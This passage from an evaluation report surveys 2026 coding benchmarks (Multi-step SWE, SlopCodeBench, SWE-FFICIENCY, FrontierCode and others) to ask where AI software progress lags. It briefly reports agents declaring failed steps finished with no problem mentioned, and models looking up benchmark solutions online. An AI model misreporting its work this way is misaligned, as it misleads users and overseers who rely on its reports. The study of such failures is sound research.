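The average gain was 0.9 for knowledge-heavy topics and about 0.6 for both logic-heavy and observation-heavy ones. These averages are based on few problems. If GPT-5 had solved two more ad hoc problems, its gain there would have been 0.7 instead of 0.4.

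GPT-5 solved fewer than half of the problems in *LiveOIBench* that involve dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions to smaller subproblems. Zou and colleagues call the topic a weakness, but in LiveCodeBench Pro it was one of o4-mini-high's strongest. Both findings can be true, because the success rates in *LiveOIBench* aren't adjusted for difficulty, and dynamic programming problems are among the hardest for people too.

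*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) separates topic from difficulty, though with only about 15 problems for each combination. On medium problems, GPT-4o solved 20% of the greedy problems, its lowest rate among four topics, and 47% of the dynamic programming problems. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well on greedy problems as on dynamic programming. It solved 73% of both at medium difficulty, its highest rate, and 33% of the greedy problems and 20% of the dynamic programming problems at hard difficulty.

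Greedy problems are only one observation-heavy topic, and none of these works covers game theory or interactive problems for models released after early 2025. The published data therefore don't show whether models have caught up on observation-heavy problems as a whole. Finding out would require the medallists' ratings by topic for an early and a recent model on the same problems.

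## Which kinds of software work lag behind in late 2026?

The best models now solve about 97% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, most of which are small repairs. The newest models still often fail on several benchmarks from 2026 that contain longer or less fully specified work. Most of these benchmarks cover models from a single period, so they show which kinds of work have low success rates, but not whether those rates are rising more slowly than for other kinds of work.

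### Building on one's own code

Developers who use an agent for months will ask it to extend code that it wrote itself. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested this with 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each. Each step is a substantial request, such as moving an interpreter for the programming language Lua from version 5.3 to 5.4, with a time limit of two to four hours. The agent starts each step from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check the new requirements and, in most tasks, the earlier ones. A run solves the task only if it passes every step.

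Nine models tried each task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps, but it solved the whole task in only 18.5% of its runs. For 38 of the 69 tasks, no run of any model succeeded.

Part of the difference in solve rates comes from the number of steps in each task. If every step had the same chance of success, independent of the others, a model would need a 92% success rate per step to solve half of all eight-step tasks. The four kinds of work in the benchmark have different numbers of steps, so their solve rates aren't directly comparable. The last column of the table gives the success rate per step that would produce each solve rate under the same assumption.

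| Kind of work | Tasks | Average steps | Solve rate, all models | Best model | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation: make a library's routines faster | 18 | 6.3 | 15.0% | 45.8% | 74% |
| Migration: move an old application to newer frameworks | 13 | 8.5 | 13.9% | 19.2% | 79% |
| Features: follow a real project's releases | 18 | 10.8 | 5.1% | 12.5% | 76% |
| Version upgrade: build a system, then update it to later versions of a standard | 20 | 7.8 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 64% |

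By this rough measure, the feature tasks are about as hard per step as the optimisation tasks, and their solve rate is low because they have more steps. Version upgrades remain the hardest.

The need to build a large system from scratch, rather than the upgrading itself, may explain why the lagging tasks are behind. All 20 version-upgrade tasks start without any implementation, so the agent must first build a complete system. The first step of the PHP task is to write an interpreter for the language, and the reference solution for that step has about 37,000 lines of C. Most feature tasks also start from nothing or from a skeleton, while migrations and optimisations start from working code. Migration had another advantage, because agents could use the internet only in those tasks.

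The two leading models have similar total scores but differ greatly on some kinds of work. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 17.8% of its runs, almost as many as Opus 5.5, but 33 of its 49 successes were on optimisation tasks. It succeeded in only one of 80 version-upgrade runs, compared with seven for Opus 5.5.

### Do early errors carry forward?

The share of runs that had passed every step so far fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of a task to 9.0% in the last fifth. For Opus 5.5, it fell from 54.7% to 19.2%. Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step, but 14.1% of those that followed a failed one.

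An early error can persist because the agent builds later code on it and later tests check the same behaviour again. But strong models on easy tasks also tend to pass many steps in a row, and weak models on hard tasks tend to fail many. Suppose that half of all runs had a 90% chance of passing each step, that the other half had a 10% chance, and that one step didn't affect the next. Agents would then pass 82% of steps after a success and 18% after a failure, a larger contrast than the real one. Separating the two explanations would require starting each step from a correct version of the earlier code, which Zeng and colleagues plan to do.

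Many runs fail before they have much work to carry forward. In one version-upgrade task, the agent writes a C program that executes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, then adapts it to 13 later sets of rules. Of 36 runs, 21 failed the first step, which asks for the complete basic program. Between 13 and 16 runs passed each of the first seven steps, 10 to 12 passed each of the next four, and 3 to 6 passed each of the last three, which add new cryptographic operations and kinds of transaction. Only three runs passed the second-to-last step, and those three solved the whole task. Three others failed that step but passed the last one, so failing one step doesn't always mean failing the next.

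Agents rarely ran out of time, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that it had finished and mentioned no problem. In a web page layout task, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floats, which are boxes that other content flows around. The public tests included two cases with floats, while the hidden tests included 22. In successful runs, agents more often compared their output with an independent reference, such as the original application, instead of relying on tests they had written from their own reading of the requirements.

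### Has repeated extension improved as fast as issue-fixing?

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) also made agents extend their own code, but in smaller steps. It contains 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. One problem starts with a program that searches Python files for text. Four checkpoints later, the program must match patterns in the structure of code, rewrite what it finds and support six languages. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a description of the required behaviour but no tests or instructions on how to organise the code.

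A solution can pass a checkpoint at three levels. The core score requires passing the tests for behaviour that the description states or shows. The isolated score requires passing all of the checkpoint's new tests, including those for edge cases and error handling, and the strict score also requires passing all tests from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models in the paper, had a core score of 66.8%, an isolated score of 28.1% and a strict score of 14.8%. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. The average core score across models fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem.

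In a blog post about an earlier version with 20 problems, Orlanski describes a mistake that persisted. The agent had to build a server that runs commands and, from the third checkpoint, accepts file contents as structured data. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a check that rejected single values as the contents of JSON files. Opus passed 93 of 103 tests, while GPT-5.3 Codex passed 100. Two checkpoints later they passed 177 and 184 of 187, so the gap was still seven tests. The strict score gives neither model any credit for these checkpoints.

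Tidier code did not make later checkpoints easier to pass, at least over sequences of three to eight checkpoints. Agents tended to add new logic to functions that were already complicated, which made messy code an obvious possible cause of later failures. When Orlanski, Roy and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, the share of complexity in such functions fell by more than half, but the strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

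Unlike Multi-step SWE, this benchmark has results for several generations of models. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the work, publishes a leaderboard for the same 196 checkpoints. The table compares those results with scores on SWE-bench Verified. The Verified scores come from Vals AI, except GPT-5.2's, which comes from gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). Gains in log-odds are in brackets.

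| Models compared | SWE-bench Verified | Core tests | Isolated | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 72.8% → 82.6% (0.6) | 54.6% → 65.3% (0.4) | 21.9% → 28.1% (0.3) | 9.7% → 14.3% (0.4) |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6% → 96.2% (1.7) | 65.3% → 70.9% (0.3) | 28.1% → 32.1% (0.2) | 14.3% → 14.3% (0.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 or 5.5 | 78.2% → 97.0% (2.2) | 65.3% → 74.0% (0.4) | 20.9% → 29.6% (0.5) | 9.7% → 14.3% (0.4) |

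Repeated extension improved only a little more slowly than issue-fixing from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but much more slowly from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. If the isolated score had gained as much in log-odds as the SWE-bench Verified score did, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed about two thirds of the checkpoints in isolation instead of one third.

The comparisons are approximate. SlopCodeBench used the Codex version of GPT-5.2, while the SWE-bench Verified score is for the general version. Vals AI stopped testing new models before it could add Opus 5.5, so the last row uses Opus 5 for SWE-bench Verified and Opus 5.5 for SlopCodeBench. Using the newer model should make the SlopCodeBench gain look larger, but the gain could also look smaller because Opus 5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort and Opus 4.6 ran at high effort.

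Much of the contrast also depends on the jump in SWE-bench Verified scores in the summer of 2026. The jump was smaller on SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, at 0.5 and 0.4 in log-odds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. SlopCodeBench scores rose by about as much over the longer stretch from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5. Progress is therefore plausibly slower on repeatedly extending code, but the difference in rate is far smaller than a comparison with SWE-bench Verified suggests.

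Flawed tests could produce the same pattern. On the strict score, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 each pass 28 checkpoints, and Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 32. Strong models' scores bunch together like this when the tests for many of the remaining tasks reject correct solutions, as happened on SWE-Bench Pro before its repair. The hidden tests include edge cases that the agent must infer, so some may have more than one reasonable answer. The core tests should be less affected, but gains on them are also modest.

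The result can even be reversed over short periods. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the core score rose from 57.7% to 67.3%, a gain of 0.4 in log-odds, while the score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 0.1.

### Bugs that the task doesn't mention

A change can pass all its tests and still break something that nobody thought to test. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the later pull request fixes a bug that the earlier one introduced. The agent receives only the earlier task and gets full credit if its code passes the tests for both that task and the later fix.

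One task concerns a library that builds Python classes from lists of fields. The agent must make a function supplied by the user run before, rather than after, the library checks the order of the fields. Users often supply a generator, which yields its values only once. After the change, the library reads the generator twice and gets nothing the second time. Storing the values first fixes this in one line, but all eleven models missed the problem.

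On average, the models completed the original task in 60.7% of cases, but completed it and avoided the later bug in only 14.8%. Five of the models fixed the bug in 91.2% of cases when given a description of it, but had earned full credit in only 19.9% without one.

The low success rate doesn't show that models are worse than human developers at anticipating problems, because Patel and colleagues selected changes in which the original developer had introduced a bug. Half of those bugs went unfixed for at least 88 days.

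Some of the gap arises because agents don't look for edge cases that they could recognise. When Patel and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to consider edge cases that the task might not state, its full-credit rate rose from 18.4% to 31.6%, while its completion rate on the original tasks fell by only about two percentage points. Claude Opus 5's full-credit rate rose from 24.5% to 32.6%, but the weaker Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 17.0% to 13.7% because the instruction led it to fail more of the original tasks.

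If this skill had improved along with the rest of programming, stronger models should avoid the later bug in a larger share of the tasks they complete. The published percentages correspond to these counts for six of the models.

| Model | Original tasks completed, of 212 | Also avoided the later bug | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39 | 13 | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54 | 16 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 127 | 36 | 28% |
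| Claude Opus 5 | 165 | 52 | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 179 | 39 | 22% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 195 | 44 | 23% |

The share does not rise with the number of completed tasks. This may be misleading, because weaker models complete mostly the easier tasks, whose side effects may also be easier to anticipate. The two 27B models are successive generations of the same size, but the difference between 13 and 16 successes is too small to estimate a rate from. The table is still a reason to suspect slow progress, which could be tested by comparing several models on only the tasks they all complete.

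### Making existing code faster

*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a large code library and a slow program that uses it. The agent must speed up the program by changing the library, without breaking the library's tests. The 498 tasks come from nine Python projects, and an expert had already achieved a speed-up on each task. The score for a task is the model's speed-up divided by the expert's. If the expert made a program 5 times as fast and the model makes it 1.2 times as fast, the score is 0.24.

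The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.225, even though 43% of its solutions were faster than the expert's and only 9% failed the tests. The average is low because Ma and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1/score. A model that matched the expert on nine tasks and reached 3% of the expert's speed-up on the tenth would average only 0.24. The benchmark's main number therefore mostly reflects a model's worst results, which a success rate can hide.

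Models did worst on tasks where the expert had found a very large speed-up or the program took a long time to run. The length of the expert's change made little difference. In one task from the data library pandas, the expert made a comparison 20.5 times as fast by avoiding a slow conversion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for data without missing values, which made it only 2.3 times as fast. Models often made small local improvements like this and then stopped well before the limit of 100 actions. More than two thirds of the experts' gains came from functions that the models never edited.

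In early 2026 this looked like a weak area for AI, but it had been improving faster than issue-fixing. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5, the share of solutions that beat the expert rose from 8% to 43%, a gain of 2.2 in log-odds. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 1.0 in log-odds between the same two models. Switching from Google's models to Anthropic's doesn't explain the difference, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat the expert in 47% of tasks. Part of the gain came from breaking fewer tests, since 40% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions had broken some. Among solutions that passed the tests, the gain is still about 1.8.

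Ma and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. In Multi-step SWE, optimisation has the highest solve rate of the four kinds of work, even though a model must beat the reference solution at every step. The tasks differ, so the two results don't form a single trend, but both are more consistent with progress on optimisation coming late than with it being slow.

### Less common programming languages

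AI models have been trained on far more Python than Erlang or F#, so they might lag in less common languages. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) contains 202 tasks in 13 such languages, taken from real issues and pull requests. About two thirds involve developing a core feature. Opus 5.5 solved 81.5% of the 202 tasks on a single attempt and 89.1% at least once in three attempts.

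Faulty tests had made the lag look much larger than it was. For 63 tasks, Dobrovolskii and colleagues changed the tests but not the task descriptions, then graded the same Opus 5.5 solutions under both versions. The success rate rose from 29.1% with the old tests to 67.2% with the new ones. They also had a model inspect 364 tasks produced by an older, automated method. In 82% of these, the model found hidden tests that required function names or exact outputs the task never specified, so a typical failure before the repairs could have been a working solution that used the wrong name.

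The selection of tasks lowers the scores further. Dobrovolskii and colleagues had 533 sound tasks and kept mostly those that a small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, didn't solve on all three attempts. If Opus 5.5 solved all the easier tasks they set aside, its success rate on the whole collection would be about 92%.

No language is consistently the weakest for the leading models, as the following examples show.

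| Language | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clojure | 13 | 51% | 74% | 82% |
| Dart | 14 | 81% | 62% | 71% |
| Erlang | 12 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| F# | 16 | 81% | 63% | 67% |
| Swift | 13 | 69% | 64% | 69% |
| All 13 languages | 202 | 75.7% | 78.4% | 81.5% |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, the success rate rose by 23 points in Clojure and fell by 19 in both Dart and F#. Each change is only about three tasks, so it is weak evidence about the language. The benchmark also has no comparable tasks in Python or another common language, so it can't be used to measure how far the less common ones lag behind.

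### Unfamiliar projects

On DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score within one percentage point of GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a difference of almost 35 points between the same four models on 100 new tasks. Engineers wrote each task for a project they knew well, often combining two kinds of work, such as making code faster and improving its error handling. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Solutions can earn partial credit, within limits based on what a project's maintainers would refuse to merge.

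Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but only about a quarter of their runs earned full credit. On the hardest task, adding a new output format to a compiler called CirC, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The author's solution earns full credit, so the task is possible, but such similar scores could mean that something required for grading is missing from the instructions.

It is unclear whether unfamiliarity causes the failures. The projects are public, so much of their code is probably in the models' training data, and the benchmark has no matching tasks from more familiar projects for comparison. Vrdoljak and colleagues also chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models, so those models were bound to score low.

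The two leading models often fail on different tasks. The correlation between their task scores is only 0.42, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly. Each score is an average of five runs, and removing the remaining variation between runs would raise the correlation only to about 0.44. Selecting hard tasks may have lowered it more, by leaving out easy tasks on which both models would have done well.

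On 14 tasks, the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by at least 40 points, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. Weaker models also sometimes beat these two leaders. In a task on cancelling jobs in the queueing library Asynq, Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 32.5% on the whole benchmark, averaged 75.6%. Both leaders scored below 60% on 20 of the 100 tasks. Those 20 are better candidates for a shared weakness, but the published results don't identify a property they have in common.

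## Is progress slower on qualities that tests do not check?

Most of the benchmarks described so far count a task as solved when the code passes its tests. Tests check what code does, but not whether its documentation is clear, whether it follows the project's conventions or whether the next programmer will understand it. AI models might improve more slowly on these qualities because of how companies train them.

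In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is easy to do at scale when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, as unit tests do. A patch that passes its tests but duplicates an existing function earns the full reward, so the training does nothing to discourage duplication. If recent progress comes mostly from this kind of training, qualities that no program checks should fall further behind those that programs do check.

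METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 described this mechanism and gave reasons why the gap might not last. AI models can also grade code, which would make it possible to train on qualities such as readability and good documentation. Agents were already making some progress on these qualities, possibly as fast as on correctness but from a lower level. METR also thought it possible, though unlikely, that these qualities matter less when AI does the programming.

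### Patches that pass the tests but need more work

For the *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. In 38% of its attempts, the model's code passed the tests those developers had written. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged none fit to merge as it stood.

Four of the 15 patches passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing errors. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring such a patch up to standard, about a third of the time the original task took. Apart from faults in the core function, problems were about as common in the patches that passed as in the 11 that failed.

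In March 2026, METR published a larger study with project maintainers, who decide what code their projects accept. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the patches, and METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI. It asked them to review as they normally would, but not to reject a patch for lacking tests, because the agents had not been told to write proper ones. That exception may partly explain why the maintainers were less severe than METR's staff had been. The tasks were also much smaller, as the human fixes averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

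The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and would have merged only 68% of them, although their projects had accepted them all. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. METR also counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. This seems fair, because when maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 tasks, they found a valid patch for only one of them.

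On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test-based score, with a standard error of 2.7. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests, but only 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore does not regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and expects better instructions to close some of it.

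### Did acceptance rise more slowly?

The adjusted acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test-based score. The standard error of 5.5 points gives a 95% range from about −1 to 20 points, so the data are compatible with no difference. METR calls this only weak evidence of slower progress, partly because the result changes a lot depending on which models and projects are included.

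| Data included | Average gap | Shortfall in yearly growth | Standard error of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 points | 9.6 points | 5.5 |
| Only models that led at their release | 20.6 points | 4.1 points | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn tasks | 18.3 points | −12.1 points | 10.0 |
| Sphinx tasks | 23.3 points | 21.4 points | 7.6 |
| pytest tasks | 43.1 points | 23.7 points | 10.5 |

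The second row leaves out GPT-5, which was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. GPT-5 came out near the end of the period, so its low acceptance rate pulls down the end of the trend line and can make a difference between companies look like a slowdown over time. On scikit-learn tasks, acceptance rose faster than the test-based score, though that result is also within the margin of error.

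Even if the quality of passing patches had stayed the same, the share of patches that maintainers accept would be expected to rise by fewer percentage points than the share that passes the tests. For example, if maintainers always accept 40% of passing patches, a 10-point rise in the share that passes raises the share they accept by only 4 points.

METR published its results both with and without the adjustment for human patches, and the underlying trends can be calculated from the two versions together. The test-based score averaged about 58% and rose by 28 percentage points a year. Before the adjustment, the maintainer acceptance rate averaged about 23% and rose by 12.5 points a year. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests. If that share had stayed constant, the acceptance rate would have risen by 11 points a year, slightly less than it did. Its slower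 growth in percentage points is therefore not evidence that passing patches were getting worse.

The change in maintainer acceptance over time tests the hypothesis more directly. On the same METR trend lines, the share of passing patches that maintainers accepted rose only from about 36% in mid-2024 to 40% in September 2025, while the share of patches that passed the tests doubled from 35% to 71%. This looks like slow progress on whatever the tests miss. But METR's trend is so uncertain that the share of passing patches accepted could have fallen from 57% to 34% or risen from 16% to 46%. Newer models also pass the tests on harder tasks, where it is probably harder to write a patch that a maintainer would accept, so models could be improving even if the share stayed constant.

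The reasons for rejection suggest that quality did improve between some models. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't work properly, broke other code or had poor code quality. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the overall acceptance rate hardly changed, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the number of patches that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality, which is the opposite of what we would expect if progress were slower on qualities that tests do not check.

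### Messier tasks improved at a similar rate

METR had looked for a similar lag a year earlier in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Two contractors and a researcher checked each of the longer tasks for 16 properties that make real work harder than a typical benchmark. The table describes six of these properties.

| Property | A task has it if... |
|---|---|
| Irreversible mistakes | a fairly weak human worker could easily make an early mistake that permanently limits the result |
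| Dynamic environment | conditions change in important ways even when the agent does nothing |
| Difficult counterfactuals | the agent can't easily tell whether its own actions caused an effect |
| No provided verification | the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer along the way |
| Implicit requirements | the result must also be useful in ways that the instructions leave unstated |
| Not purely automatic scoring | a person has to judge part of the result |

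The fifth property is close to what a maintainer looks for. The paper's example is a request to train a good small AI model. A model that reached the required accuracy but took a minute to produce each word fragment would meet the stated conditions and still be useless.

Models had lower success rates on messier tasks, but among tasks under an hour, those rates rose about as much on messier tasks as on tidier ones. Kwa and colleagues also found no plateau on the messier tasks. They had defined messiness by properties that seemed to trouble the models of the time. This should have made the newest models look worse on messy tasks and the trend look slower, so the similar trends are more convincing.

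However, the tasks were not very messy. They had 3.2 of the 16 properties on average and never more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Short tasks with many of the properties were especially rare, so even the messier half of the tasks under an hour was fairly tidy. Software also scored most of the tasks. The comparison shows that messy conditions didn't slow progress much, but it is weaker evidence about qualities that no software grades.

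Messiness can also affect people and models differently. In one experiment, METR took a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of research papers, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and made the question vaguer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing and guessed. Without that phrase in the question, it searched more widely. A property that makes tasks harder for people therefore does not always identify the tasks on which models lag.

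### Is secure code lagging behind correct code?

Security flaws are an obvious place to look for slow progress, because a program can do everything its users ask and still let an attacker in. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can fix such programs. Each task starts with a program that passes all its functional tests but contains planted vulnerabilities, and a hidden set of attacks succeeds against it. Without being told where the vulnerabilities are, the agent must find and repair all of them so that the attacks fail and the functional tests still pass.

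Luo and colleagues tested nine leading models in two harnesses on 353 tasks covering six programming languages and 151 types of vulnerability. The best combination of model and harness succeeded on 28.3% of the tasks. That rate is far below the scores of leading models on ordinary repairs, but some of the difference comes from all-or-nothing grading. If a task had three unrelated vulnerabilities, an agent that repaired each with a probability of 66% would succeed only 29% of the time.

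The result also can't show whether security is improving slowly, because it covers models from a single period. And finding flaws in an existing program doesn't show how often models introduce flaws in the code they write. A direct test would have several generations of models write the same programs, run functional tests and attacks on each program, and track the share of working programs that are also secure. The closest comparison, in the previous section, covers ordinary bugs that a task didn't mention. Stronger models were no more likely to avoid these bugs in the tasks they completed.

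Even if security has lagged, the training hypothesis doesn't imply that it must keep lagging. Software can grade security much as it grades correctness, because an attack either succeeds or fails. AI agents wrote the SecProbe tasks, including the attacks and the reference repairs, and an automatic checker filtered the tasks. A company could use the same method to produce large numbers of training tasks.

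### Grading what a maintainer would merge

The AI company Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' judgement into a benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The developers also wrote the grading criteria. Some are blocking criteria, which a patch must meet before the maintainer would merge it, and others cover qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

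Grading is fully automated, but it covers more than whether the code works. The grading program runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the fix can't detect the problem. It also checks whether the patch changes unrelated files, and a language model judges style and design. If a good solution differs from the reference only in the names it uses, another language model adapts the tests to it. This should avoid many of the unfair rejections found in SWE-bench Verified.

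In one task, the agent must create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The result looks the same to users, so an ordinary test would accept it. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The patch fails a blocking criterion and scores zero.

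Opus 4.8 had the best score in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. It therefore scored about 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50.

A revised version, FrontierCode 1.1, allows comparisons between generations of models. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says its main score covers the 100 hardest tasks, and that runs in which a model looked up the solution online score zero. The table compares FrontierCode results from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) with results on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4, whose tasks use the command line. Gains in log-odds are in brackets, but they are only a rough guide for FrontierCode because its scores include partial credit.

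| Models compared | FrontierCode 1.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 to SWE-2 | 44.2% → 50.0% (0.2) | 68.5% → 73.0% (0.2) | 21.5% → 27.3% (0.3) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 47.5% → 53.3% (0.2) | 72.7% → 74.1% (0.1) | 37.3% → 57.9% (0.8) |
| SWE-1.7 to SWE-2 | 42.0% → 50.0% (0.3) | 37.7% → 73.0% (1.5) | 7.6% → 27.3% (1.5) |

The first row is the most direct evidence on the training hypothesis. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 additional reinforcement learning, so the difference between the two models comes from that training. The training improved the FrontierCode score about as much as the DeepSWE score. But Cognition also makes FrontierCode, and may have rewarded the qualities it grades when training SWE-2. If so, the result would fit the idea that models improve on whatever their developers can grade.

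The other two rows are harder to interpret. From SWE-1.7 to SWE-2, scores rose far less on FrontierCode than on the other two benchmarks, as the hypothesis predicts. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, they rose more on FrontierCode than on DeepSWE, but less than on Terminal-Bench 4. The benchmarks also contain different kinds of work, so the stricter grading may not be the cause of a smaller gain.

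Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blocking criteria. The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should work out for itself. For example, if the instructions report a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* lists 132 tasks in its own implementation of the benchmark. Cognition tested eight models, including these five, on both versions of FrontierCode.

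| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

The scores dropped because the benchmark is harder, not because the models got worse. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-6 Astra and SWE-2 are about one point apart on DeepSWE and three points apart on FrontierCode 1.1, but 19 points apart on FrontierCode 2.0.

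Ability affects scores less on a slow subclass, so strong and weak models should score closer together there. But the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 is wider on FrontierCode 2.0 than on version 1.1, at 1.4 in log-odds compared with 0.4. This is a reason to doubt that thoroughness improves only slightly as models get better overall. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the eight models come from different companies rather than successive generations, and because a patch has to meet every blocking criterion, which magnifies small differences between models.

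The benefit of Cognition's extra training of SWE-2 carried over to the stricter grading in version 2.0. SWE-2 led Kimi K3, the model it started from, by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0, and Kimi K3 lost more in log-odds than SWE-2 did. SWE-2's fall from third to sixth place among the eight models therefore doesn't by itself show that Cognition trained it too narrowly for the older version.

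## How are lagging groups found when nobody has named them?

The groups compared so far, such as long tasks, observation-heavy problems and repeated extensions of the same code, all had names before anyone measured them. A group with slow progress might not match any of these names. Finding one requires sorting tasks into groups and comparing how fast success rises in each, but most published methods only do the sorting.

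### Labels fixed in advance

The simplest method is to label each task before running any model, using categories such as estimated human time, kind of work or programming language, and then calculate a success rate for each label. The main advantage of these labels is that the models' results can't influence them.

*Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) labels 300 command-line tasks by human language and by category. Native speakers of ten languages wrote most of the tasks around local conventions. In one, the agent must fit Japanese log lines into a 40-column terminal, where some characters take up more columns than others. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 63.1%, but its scores ranged from 53.3% on text handling to 71.3% on text conversion.

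A label can identify a weak group without explaining why it is weak. The leading models did worst in German and Hindi. When Kim and colleagues gave three models English translations of tasks written in three languages, no success rate changed by more than 7 points. They concluded that the models struggled with the local rules and data, not the language of the instructions.

Labels can only reveal groups that somebody has thought of, and they may have little to do with difficulty. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified and found that a task's project explains only 7% of the variation in difficulty, so splitting the score by project would miss most of the differences in difficulty between tasks.

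### Bands based on the models' own results

Grouping tasks by pass rate requires no existing labels. Kim and colleagues ran six models five times on each task and pooled the 30 results. They called a task easy if at least two thirds of the runs passed, hard if fewer than one third did, and medium otherwise. This gave 133 easy, 86 medium and 81 hard tasks.

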